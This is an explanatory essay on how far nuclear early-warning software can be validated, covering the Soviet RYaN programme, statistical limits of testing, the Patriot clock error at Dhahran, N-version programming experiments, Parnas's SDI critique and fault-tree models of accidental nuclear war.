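In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the United States was preparing for war, and made warning of a nuclear attack the first priority of Soviet intelligence. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board writes that Andropov gave a special institute until November to define what agents should look for, although its staff asked for more time. Some officers in the field thought the hurried requirements were badly conceived. Agents were to report on the president's airborne command post and the National Security Council, and also on movements of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings.

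In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer published the East German security service (Stasi) files on this effort, which they call RYaN. A later KGB catalogue listed 292 indicators, some involving activity around government buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot. In 1986 the East Germans reported covering 226 of the indicators, though "in varying degrees".

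Fischer, a retired CIA officer, points out in the same work that some of the indicators, such as a mass slaughter of cattle, mirrored how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war. He suggests that the KGB may have taken its template from the German invasion of 1941. An army mobilising millions of men gives many such signs, but a large part of the American nuclear force was always ready to fire.

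He also finds no sign that the two services ranked the indicators, weighted them or decided how many would amount to a warning. This matters because one harmless event can set off many indicators at once. Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, would have matched several, including large troop flights, the use of protective gear and a change in communications. If each of ten independent indicators is twice as likely before an attack as at other times, seeing all ten multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,024. If a single exercise set off all ten, they may only double the odds.

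There was also a circular chain, though it ran through people rather than software. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, Moscow required its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Moscow then took alarm at the reports and asked for more. A static checker would have missed this loop, because no written rule made a report count as evidence for the request that had produced it.

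### Did anyone act on it?

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Soviet leaders' fear of an attack was real, but that VRYAN's influence on them was "not clear". The program reportedly sent a monthly report to the Politburo, the top leadership. Almost all the Politburo's senior members had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that a numerical model would appeal to them, but it found no link between the model and any military plan. One sentence in the released text mentions a preemptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the censor removed the words before it, so readers cannot tell whose view this was.

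Later writers have drawn firmer but conflicting conclusions. War on the Rocks (2021) quotes the analyst Steve Blank's claim that the superpowers "drew near to accidental nuclear war" because of computer models. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, draws on archives from across the former Soviet bloc and describes RYaN as "little more than a fledgling research and development project" at the time of Able Archer and for years afterwards.

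The Stasi files support Miles on the collection of indicators. The KGB did not create a division to run the collection until July 1984, and at that point it had filled only 50 of the 300 posts. East German collection began in earnest in 1985. But the scoring model was older than the collection effort, and Miles's finding is compatible with the model already producing monthly reports. The evidence for those reports is weaker because it comes from intelligence sources that the released text does not identify.

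The program was probably more a product of the fear of attack than a cause of it. Andropov was already warning of war when he ordered the collection to begin, though he seems to have been less certain in private. In July 1981 he told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". Nobody has produced evidence that a VRYAN score led to any military action.

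### Why experts and past cases cannot settle it

The usual way to validate an expert system is to compare its answers with correct ones. Preece describes two substitutes for cases where there are no agreed correct answers. Developers can treat the opinion of experts as the standard, or ask a separate panel to judge answers from the system and from human experts without knowing which is which.

Neither would have exposed the flaw in VRYAN. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reports that KGB officers in Moscow generally agreed that the United States might strike if it became much stronger, although many of the specialists on America doubted some of Andropov's views. A panel of such officers would have approved a model that contained that premise. Preece recommends testing a system with different experts from those who helped build it. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign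 intelligence, might have been a good choice, because he had agents inside NATO and was sceptical of the alert. Instead, the KGB demanded that his service's list of indicators conform strictly to its own.

Agreement can also look better than it is. Suppose experts review 1,000 events and call ten of them threats, while a program never calls anything a threat. The two agree 99 percent of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

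κ = (p₀ − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

p₀ is the observed agreement and p_c is the agreement expected by chance. In this example both are 0.99, so kappa is 0, which correctly shows that the program has no skill. But a kappa of 1 would mean only that the program's answers matched those of the experts perfectly, and the experts might all be wrong.

Past cases also give little help in checking rules about an event that has never happened. Suppose one model puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The chance of 40 years without an attack is 67 percent under the first model and 96 percent under the second. Forty years without an attack therefore favour the second model by a factor of only about 1.4, which is unlikely to persuade anyone who has a reason to prefer the first.

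History offers some evidence against VRYAN's premise. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. After 1991, when Russia's economy shrank to a small fraction of America's, the United States still did not attack. But a defender of the model could reply that the political situation was different each time, and that the premise was only that the Americans *might* attack.

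Testers can still validate some parts of a warning system without an attack. Preece cites a suggestion by the computer scientist John Rushby to set minimum requirements for what a system must always do and must never do, even if nobody can define the best answer. For the invented rules above, one such requirement might be that confidence is never high when both sensors are out. Testers can also use peacetime records to measure how often each indicator appears when no attack is coming. The KGB could have counted the cars in the White House parking lot during ordinary weeks and ordinary crises, but it could not have found out how many there would be on the eve of a nuclear war.

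## How much confidence can testing give?

Testing means running software on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the right answers. It can expose errors that static checks miss, such as a wrong threshold, but only if one of the chosen inputs triggers them. No test results for a current warning system appear to be public, so the evidence here comes from statistical theory, two programming experiments, and GAO's audit of an air-defence system that failed in battle.

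### What each kind of test can find

A unit test runs one small part of a program by itself. For the rule that grades sensor coverage, a tester might enter 24.9, 25 and 75.1 percent and check that the answers are red, yellow and green. Unit tests take little effort, but parts that pass separately can still fail together. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* lists failure to test the whole system among the flaws in the Pentagon's software testing.

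Replay testing runs the software on recorded sensor data. The recordings contain real clouds, satellites and interference, so replay is a good test for false alarms. Engineers can also replay an old signal to check that a repaired rule no longer misclassifies it. But a recording covers only the conditions present when it was made. Data recorded by a Soviet satellite in June would probably not have contained the alignment of Sun and clouds that seems to have caused the false alarm of September 1983.

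Recordings contain no attacks, so testers have to simulate them. A simulated attack can show whether the software would count 500 missiles correctly and send the number to the right command posts in time, but not whether real missiles would look like the simulated ones. If the simulator and the software share a wrong assumption about an enemy missile, the software will still pass the test. Running simulated attacks on a live system is also dangerous, which is why NORAD set up an off-site test facility.

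A stress test overloads the system, with thousands of objects at once, say, or weeks of uninterrupted running, to see whether it runs out of memory or falls behind. Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, though testers can inject only the faults they think of. Before June 1980, a tester who changed a 0 to a 2 in one of NORAD's outgoing messages would have discovered that no program checked the numbers.

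In parallel running, a new system receives the same live signals as the old one, while officers act only on the old one's output. This is the most realistic test for false alarms because it includes signals nobody anticipated. It is also slow, and somebody has to judge every disagreement between the two systems. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) states that the risk of a new alarm system is relatively easy to assess only if it mimics the old one almost perfectly. But a military that buys a new warning system usually wants it to behave differently from the old one.

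None of these tests can include a real attack. Foreign test launches give the sensors real missiles to detect, but usually only a few at a time. An attack might combine hundreds of missiles with decoys, jamming, nuclear explosions and the loss of some sensors, and the enemy would try to make the combination unfamiliar.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a system gives the wrong output with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

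(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A system with failure probability p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on p after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 at this confidence level therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial is a 30-minute simulated attack in real time, that is 625 days of continuous testing. The 95 percent means that a system with a failure probability above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95 percent of such test series.

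If the system fails, engineers will want to correct the error. Strictly, the count then starts again, because the correction may have introduced a new error.

This calculation works for misses, which can happen only during an attack. A false alarm can happen at any time, so testers have to count years of operation instead of trials. If a system runs for T years without a false alarm, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/T a year, so showing a rate below one a century would take 300 years. Aircraft makers can shorten such a test by adding up the flying hours of a whole fleet, but running a hundred copies of the warning software wouldn't help, because copies connected to the same satellites would all receive the same signals. Testers can speed up the test only by using simulated or recorded inputs.

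Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for a stricter requirement from aviation, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, to see such a system fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the wait would still be 114 years.

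Reliability growth models use the times between past failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the next repair, but they don't remove the need for long testing. The errors that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs bring less improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose testers corrected each error as they found it. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for another program and calculated that finding the last error that had to be corrected to meet the aviation requirement would have taken about 340,000 years.

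They allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to about 16 months. The sensor software in a warning system does not qualify, because satellites and radars send data constantly. The rules near the end of the chain might qualify. Blair's two-out-of-three formula, for example, has only eight combinations of inputs, so a tester could try them all in a minute.

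### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that somebody who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure should put its chance of running another t hours without one at t₀ / (t₀ + t). By this formula, a warning system that had gone a year without a false warning would have an even chance of going another year without one, and a 1 in 11 chance of going another ten.

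People usually know more about a system than its test results. They may know that the same team has built similar systems successfully, that the design is simple, or that engineers have proved parts of it correct. Bayes' rule can combine such knowledge with the test results, but weak knowledge adds little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want to show that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only a thousand. They would need to be almost that confident in the program before testing began.

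A team's record seldom justifies that much confidence. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, and nobody knew beforehand how good it was, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing. The formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

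Simpler design is the better response to the limits of testing, because it leaves engineers with less to establish through tests. Littlewood and Strigini recommend small changes to proven designs, and separate, simple subsystems for the functions on which safety depends. They also suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to provide other protection. Soviet commanders had similar protection in 1983, because they planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

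Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But testers then have to trust the simulator and whatever program supplies the correct answers. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal limit on the dependability anyone could demonstrate. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on how much its owners can spend on evidence. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in every case.

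Doubt about the evidence can matter more than the failure rate estimated from tests. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to make cautious claims from an expert's uncertain judgement. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If she is wrong, the system could in the worst case fail every time, which would make the overall chance of failure on the next demand about 1 in 100. A few successful tests would show that the system does not always fail, but it could still pass every test and fail in a real attack.

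### Inputs missing from the tests

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are representative, meaning that each kind of input appears in the tests about as often as it will in use. Unanticipated inputs break this condition by definition. If they make up a share u of real inputs, the overall failure probability is

p = (1 − u) × q + u × v

where q is the failure probability on foreseen inputs and v is the failure probability on unanticipated ones. Tests on foreseen inputs measure only q. Suppose one real input in 1,000 is of a kind nobody foresaw, and the system gets half of these wrong. It will then fail at least once in 2,000 inputs, even if it has passed 30,000 tests and its bound is 1 in 10,000. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound and leave the real figure unchanged. At Thule, a million simulated missiles within 3,000 miles would not have revealed how the radar would respond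 to the Moon.

Live running includes unanticipated inputs in their natural proportions, so it can give a valid bound on the rate of false alarms in peacetime, though this takes a long time. The bound might not hold in a crisis, when exercises, jamming and unusual flights would change the mix of signals. There is no representative sample for missed attacks, because nobody has seen a large missile attack on a country with such a system.

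### Dhahran, February 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot interceptor battery guarding the nearby air base had failed to track it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a target would appear next, the software converted this count to seconds with only 24 binary digits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The conversion therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth counted, and the total error grew for as long as the system ran. The software used the result to place a "range gate", the area where the radar would look for the target, and ignored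 everything outside it.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the shift was large enough for the Patriot to lose a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. (GAO's distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles an hour it gives for a Scud.)

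The Patriot's designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe. They expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries mostly stayed put and faced missiles more than twice as fast as those targets.

Suppose testers had run 30,000 simulated interceptions of Scuds, each within an hour of switching the system on. The range gate would have shifted by at most 7 metres, too little for the clock error to cause a failure. With no other faults, the 3/n rule would have put the failure probability below 1 in 10,000, even though the system could not track a Scud after running for a day. The rule assumes that p is the same in every trial, but here p depended on how long the system had been running. Butler and Finelli warn in a footnote that if p varies during a mission, testers would have to measure it separately at each point.

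A single two-day endurance test could have exposed the fault, and the Army ran one after the war. American commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots for fear of causing a shutdown, but Israeli commanders used them, and their data gave the first warning. On 11 February, the Army's Patriot office received data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Since the shift was proportional to time, it would reach 50 percent, the point at which tracking failed, after 20 hours.

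According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to work this out. They assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. Restarting the computer took at most 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

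### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A spare computer protects against broken hardware, but if it runs the same program it will make the same mistakes. One proposed solution is to have separate teams write several versions from the same specification, and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

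Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence system. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

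Most of the programs, 23 in all, were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software research, calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 inputs on which at least two programs failed.

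Version 8 failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from the other university, failed on all of them, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Version 18 would have been an excellent backup because it never failed on the same input as version 8. Knowing how the students had worked would not have helped a buyer choose between them.

The shared errors were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programmers working independently tend to make mistakes in the same places because the same parts of a problem are hard for all of them.

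The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson point out, however, that their most experienced real-time programmer made some of the same errors as others. They concluded only that nobody can calculate the combined reliability of multiple versions by assuming that they fail independently, not that multiple versions are useless.

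*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many shared failures came from one geometric mistake, which appeared in different programming languages and in programs written by different companies' AI systems. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

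That average makes voting look slightly more effective than it is, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387. A vote easily removes an error that only one program makes. But some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members made the same mistake.

The designers of a warning system could not find the probability of both the main program and the backup failing by multiplying their separate failure probabilities. Testing the two together would reveal frequent shared failures, like those of versions 8 and 20, but could easily miss rare ones. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and versions fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no shared failure, and anyone who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of shared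 failures several hundredfold. All versions would also share any gap in the specification.

### Parnas and the software for "Star Wars"

In 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, would have needed software to detect an attack, distinguish warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas, who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, resigned from the panel advising the project on computing. He explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

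Parnas's central argument was that large programs become reliable only through use, because nobody writes them correctly the first time. Engineers test them under realistic conditions, users find more errors, and programmers correct those too. He described programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships to make changes, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Programmers could not correct a missile defence this way, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war that ended too soon for anyone to repair the software. They would also have to guess how enemy weapons and decoys would behave, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. Parnas concluded that "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system".

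Parnas did not expect rule-based AI to help. He thought that rules taken from human experts were inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and that programmers patched them by adding a new rule for each case the existing rules got wrong. He believed this made the programs hard to predict.

The Los Angeles Times, in *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, reported that others thought Parnas had been too quick to judge a concept that nobody had fully developed. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1985) gave the best reply on testing. He argued that testers could create simulated battles more complex and demanding than a real attack, and that opponents had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure". Supporters also questioned whether the defence needed one enormous program. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposed many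 small computers with separate software, so that one error would be less likely to disable everything.

McCarthy was right that engineers can find many of the errors without a war. But passing a harder test does not guarantee that a system will handle an easier case. A Patriot might have passed a simulated raid by a hundred aircraft in its first hour of operation and still missed one Scud on its fifth day. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually fails on particular combinations of events, not because a load has exceeded its strength, so they value stress tests mainly as a way to find errors. Separate programs would limit the damage from a single error, but they could still share mistakes, as the students' programs did. They would also have to work together under conditions that nobody had tested.

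Parnas's argument applies only partly to early warning. Warning of attack was just the first of eight functions he listed for the defence software, and a warning system gets years of real use before any war. Its sensors detect sunlight, satellites and test launches every day, and its engineers can learn from each false alarm. They have no such experience with a large attack, so his objection still applies to missed attacks and to how the system might behave once it began losing sensors.

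## How does fault-tree analysis trace the causes of a false alarm?

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one unwanted event, such as a false warning on a command post's display, and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. It can therefore cover failures too rare to appear in any test. No fault tree of a working early-warning system appears to be public, so the evidence here comes from engineering handbooks, worked examples with invented numbers, and academic models built from unclassified data.

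### A method from the missile programme

Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault-tree analysis for the Minuteman, the US Air Force's land-based nuclear missile. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* dates the method to a 1961 safety evaluation of the missile's launch control system, while Boeing's guide *Fault Tree for Safety* gives 1962. Boeing used the method on the Minuteman and later on a supersonic airliner. Its guide reports that the Air Force rated the Minuteman its safest intercontinental missile, but Boeing was describing its own work, and the rating doesn't show how much of the safety came from fault trees.

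Other industries were slower to adopt it. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early Apollo calculation gave NASA a very low chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back alive. The result was so low that NASA avoided such calculations until the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. The nuclear power industry began using them after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) then wrote what became the standard guide, *Fault Tree Handbook*, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

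### How to build a tree

The analyst first chooses the unwanted event that goes at the top of the tree. It has to be specific. "SAC's display shows missiles when there are none" is better than "The warning system fails," which would cover both false alarms and misses, even though they have different causes.

Next the analyst learns how the system works and how people actually use it, and draws the immediate causes below the top event. An OR gate joins the causes if any one of them would be enough, and an AND gate joins them if they must all occur together. The analyst repeats this for each cause, stopping at basic events, such as a failed chip or a switch in the wrong position, that are simple enough that their probability is known or can be estimated. Boeing also uses an INHIBIT gate for a cause that leads to the next event only some of the time.

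For the false displays of 1979 and 1980, a small tree might have an OR gate at the top with three branches:

- A sensor mistakes something harmless for a missile, AND the staff at the site do not catch the mistake.
- A simulation is running, AND its data have a path to the live display.
- A fault changes a number in an outgoing message, AND no program compares the message with its source.

A cut set is a group of basic events that together produce the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. This tree has three minimal cut sets of two events each. But before June 1980 NORAD had no program that compared outgoing messages with their sources, so the second event in the last branch was always true and a faulty chip was a cut set by itself. Engineers usually look first for the cut sets with the fewest events.

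A tree can also hide a short cut set if the same event appears in two places. On 3 June 1980, false numbers appeared on both SAC's display and the Pentagon's. Suppose SAC's display is wrong if the multiplexer at NORAD fails (M) or if SAC's own equipment does (X), and the Pentagon's is wrong if the multiplexer fails or if the Pentagon's own equipment does (Y). For both displays to be wrong:

(M or X) and (M or Y) = M or (X and Y)

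The AND gate on the left suggests that it takes two failures, but the multiplexer alone is enough. Say M has a probability of 0.001 on a given day, and X and Y have 0.01 each. An analyst who treated the two displays as independent would multiply roughly 0.011 by 0.011 and get 0.00012. To calculate it correctly, one multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and then adds up the sets. That gives 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0011, about nine times as high. (The sum counts any overlap between sets twice, which hardly matters when the probabilities are small.)

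The time a fault lasts before somebody finds it also matters. In one of Boeing's examples, a safety monitor prevents harm when a component fails, unless the monitor has already failed. Suppose a program that checks NORAD's messages silently stops working once in ten years on average. If technicians test it every month, a failure lasts two weeks on average, and the program is out of action about 0.4 percent of the time. If they test it once a year, the share rises to about 5 percent.

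### False alarms and misses need different trees

If a rule requires both a satellite and a radar to report a launch, the tree for a false alarm has an AND gate at the top, because both sensors must report a missile that isn't there. The tree for a miss has an OR gate, because one sensor's failure to detect the launch is enough. If the rule accepts a report from either sensor, the false-alarm tree has the OR gate and the miss tree has the AND gate. The table uses an invented 0.01 chance of each kind of error for every source and assumes that the sources err independently.

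| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sources | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Both of two sources | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two of three sources | 0.000298 | 0.000298 |

The two-of-three rule keeps both errors low because it takes two mistakes to cause either one, but it needs a third source.

The false-alarm tree and the tree for misses have different basic events, so swapping the gates is not enough to turn one into the other. Sunlight on clouds belongs in the false-alarm tree, and a broken radar belongs in the tree for misses. A filter that rejects sunlight makes one event in the false-alarm tree less likely, but it adds an event to the tree for misses because it might also reject a real plume. The rules can also affect which tree an event belongs in. If Blair was right that NORAD treated an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack, a broken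 radar can also help cause a false alarm.

### What a common cause does to a vote

The figure of 0.000298 for the two-of-three vote comes from adding the chance that exactly two sources err to the chance that all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

Now suppose that a tenth of each source's errors have a common cause that misleads all three at once. The common cause has a probability of 0.001, and each source still errs by itself with a probability of 0.009. The vote is now wrong with probability

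0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.00124

This is about four times as high, although no single source has become less reliable. The common cause is a new single-event cut set that accounts for 80 percent of the total.

Better sensors help much less when some of their errors have a common cause. Cutting each source's error rate from 0.01 to 0.001 would reduce the vote's error rate about a hundredfold if the sources were independent, but only about twelvefold if a tenth of the errors still had a common cause. In the second case, nearly all the vote's remaining errors would be shared ones.

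The figure of one tenth is invented, and there seems to be no published measurement for early warning. An analyst can improve on a guessed percentage by naming the possible common causes, such as a solar flare or a computer that handles every sensor's reports, and giving each one its own place in the tree. Engineers can then try to remove them.

### Fault trees for software

To trace a fault in software, the analyst starts with a dangerous output and works back through the program to find the conditions that would lead to it. It makes little sense to give a line of code a failure rate per hour, because software doesn't wear out as a chip does. A programming error produces the same wrong output whenever the same conditions arise.

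The five invented rules for grading confidence, which a static checker could search for conflicts, also work as an example here. Let the top event be that the software reports high confidence when there is no attack. R1 gives high confidence when both sensors detect a launch, and R4 does so when the satellite detects one and political tension is high. R5 is redundant, so it adds no minimal cut set. If S is a false detection by the satellite, R a false detection by the radar and H high tension, then the top event is:

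(S and R) or (S and H) = S and (R or H)

Every cut set contains S, a false detection by the satellite, so a false detection by the radar can never produce high confidence without S. The satellite is therefore the first place to look for improvements. The second cut set contains only one error, S, because high tension is not a fault.

That cut set assumes that R4 takes priority over R2, the rule that gives low confidence when the satellite detects a launch and a working radar does not. If R2 takes priority, S and H are no longer enough to cause the false alarm, and the radar must also be out of action. A checker can find the conflict between R2 and R4, but the tree shows how resolving it one way or the other changes which failures can cause a false alarm.

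Fault-tree analysis works well for five rules, but NORAD's computers ran more than 10 million instructions. An analyst could therefore trace only a few especially dangerous outputs, and probably only through the parts of the program closest to them. The method also covers only outputs that someone has already identified as dangerous.

### Early models of accidental war

Researchers have also used this kind of reasoning to estimate how often a false alarm might lead to nuclear war. Marsh describes several early attempts, including one from the early 1980s by Bernard Bereanu, who treated the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as one connected machine in which a false alarm in one part would automatically set off the rest. A fault tree of these systems would include AND gates that Bereanu left out, because, as Marsh objected, separate computers control the launch of missiles and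 people evaluate the data at every step.

In their 1984 computer simulation, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that a country would retaliate automatically if it could not resolve the alarm in time. Marsh rejected both choices. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded in *Accidental Nuclear War* that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about half the time during a lengthy crisis. They assumed a policy of launch on warning, under which evidence from one type of sensor is enough for a launch.

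Marsh's own results depended heavily on that policy. Her estimate of at least 19,467 years before an accidental war assumed launch under attack, which requires both satellites and radar. She calculated that if the president instead launched on the first serious alarm that went unconfirmed, the average wait could be as short as one year.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1 percent a year. He argues that partial failures contain information about disasters that have not happened yet. For example, the fatal Concorde crash of July 2000 began with a tyre failure that pierced a fuel tank. No Concorde had crashed before, but its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank.

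Hellman admits that nuclear crises are harder to analyse than equipment failures, because crises vary in severity and depend on what people decide, whereas a pump in a power plant either works or does not. Some of his numbers are based on very little evidence. During a dispute over an airport in Kosovo in 1999, an American general gave an order that risked combat with Russian troops, and a British general refused to carry it out. Hellman suggests a rough starting estimate of 50 percent for the chance that the generals would have agreed to carry out such an order, because one of the two was in favour.

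### From a false alarm to a launch

Barrett and colleagues produced the most detailed public fault tree. Its top event is American or Russian leaders deliberately launching missiles because mistaken signs lead them to believe the other country is attacking. The tree excludes launches without orders.

An OR gate at the top of the fault tree joins two branches, one for quiet times and one for crises. In the quiet branch, an alarm must be serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers must promote it to a missile attack conference, and leaders must then decide to launch. The crisis branch has the same steps but also includes less serious alarms. A warning that would normally end at a missile display conference counts if nobody has resolved it by the time leaders have to decide. An attack by nuclear terrorists can also start the sequence in either branch.

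The model treats alarms as a Poisson process, which means that they arrive at random at a steady average rate. If the rate is x a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). At an OR gate the rates of the different causes add up, and at an AND gate the model multiplies a rate by the probability of each further condition:

x = Σᵢ xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

Here xᵢ is the yearly rate of one type of alarm, and each p is the probability of a condition that must also hold, such as a decision to launch.

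For the lesser alarms, one of those conditions is that the alarm outlasts the decision time. Barrett and colleagues calculate the probability of this with their exponential formula for resolution times, e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average resolution time. For an apparent attack on the United States with land-based missiles, the most likely decision time is 15.25 minutes if leaders wait for both satellites and radar. If the average resolution time is 3.5 minutes, about 1.3 percent of alarms would still be unresolved by then.

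The model assumes, however, that both countries switch to launch on warning in a crisis. They then have more time to decide, because they don't wait for a second type of sensor. The table uses the most likely values for a crisis.

| Apparent attack | Decision time (minutes) | Chance that the alarm is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, on the United States | 20.25 | 0.3% |
| Land-based missiles, on Russia | 16 | 1% |
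| Submarine missiles, on the United States | 3.25 | 40% |
| Submarine missiles, on Russia | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

The result depends almost entirely on whether an alarm looks like a submarine launch, and the model assumes that half do on average. With these values, and with the average American alarm rate applied to each country, a three-week crisis would produce about 17 alarms, six still unresolved when time ran out. If that is roughly right, the main protection in a crisis is that officers and leaders refuse to act on an unresolved alarm, and the model includes almost no data on how often they would refuse.

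### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Range in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 0.06, most likely 0.02 | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 |
| False alarms | Yearly counts of conferences | US figures for 1977 to 1983 |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
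| Chance that leaders launch, in quiet times | 0 to 1, average one third | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| Chance that leaders launch, in a crisis | 0 to 1, average one half | No cases |

Barrett and colleagues used a range of values for each input. Their program picked a value at random from each range, calculated the yearly probability of a mistaken launch, and repeated this 10,000 times, using a sampling method that spreads the picks evenly over each range. The spread of the 10,000 results shows how uncertain the estimate is. More runs would make the distribution smoother but would not add any knowledge about the inputs.

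They also repeated the calculation assuming that leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis. The figures below are the same in the preprint and the published article.

| Yearly probability of a mistaken launch | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
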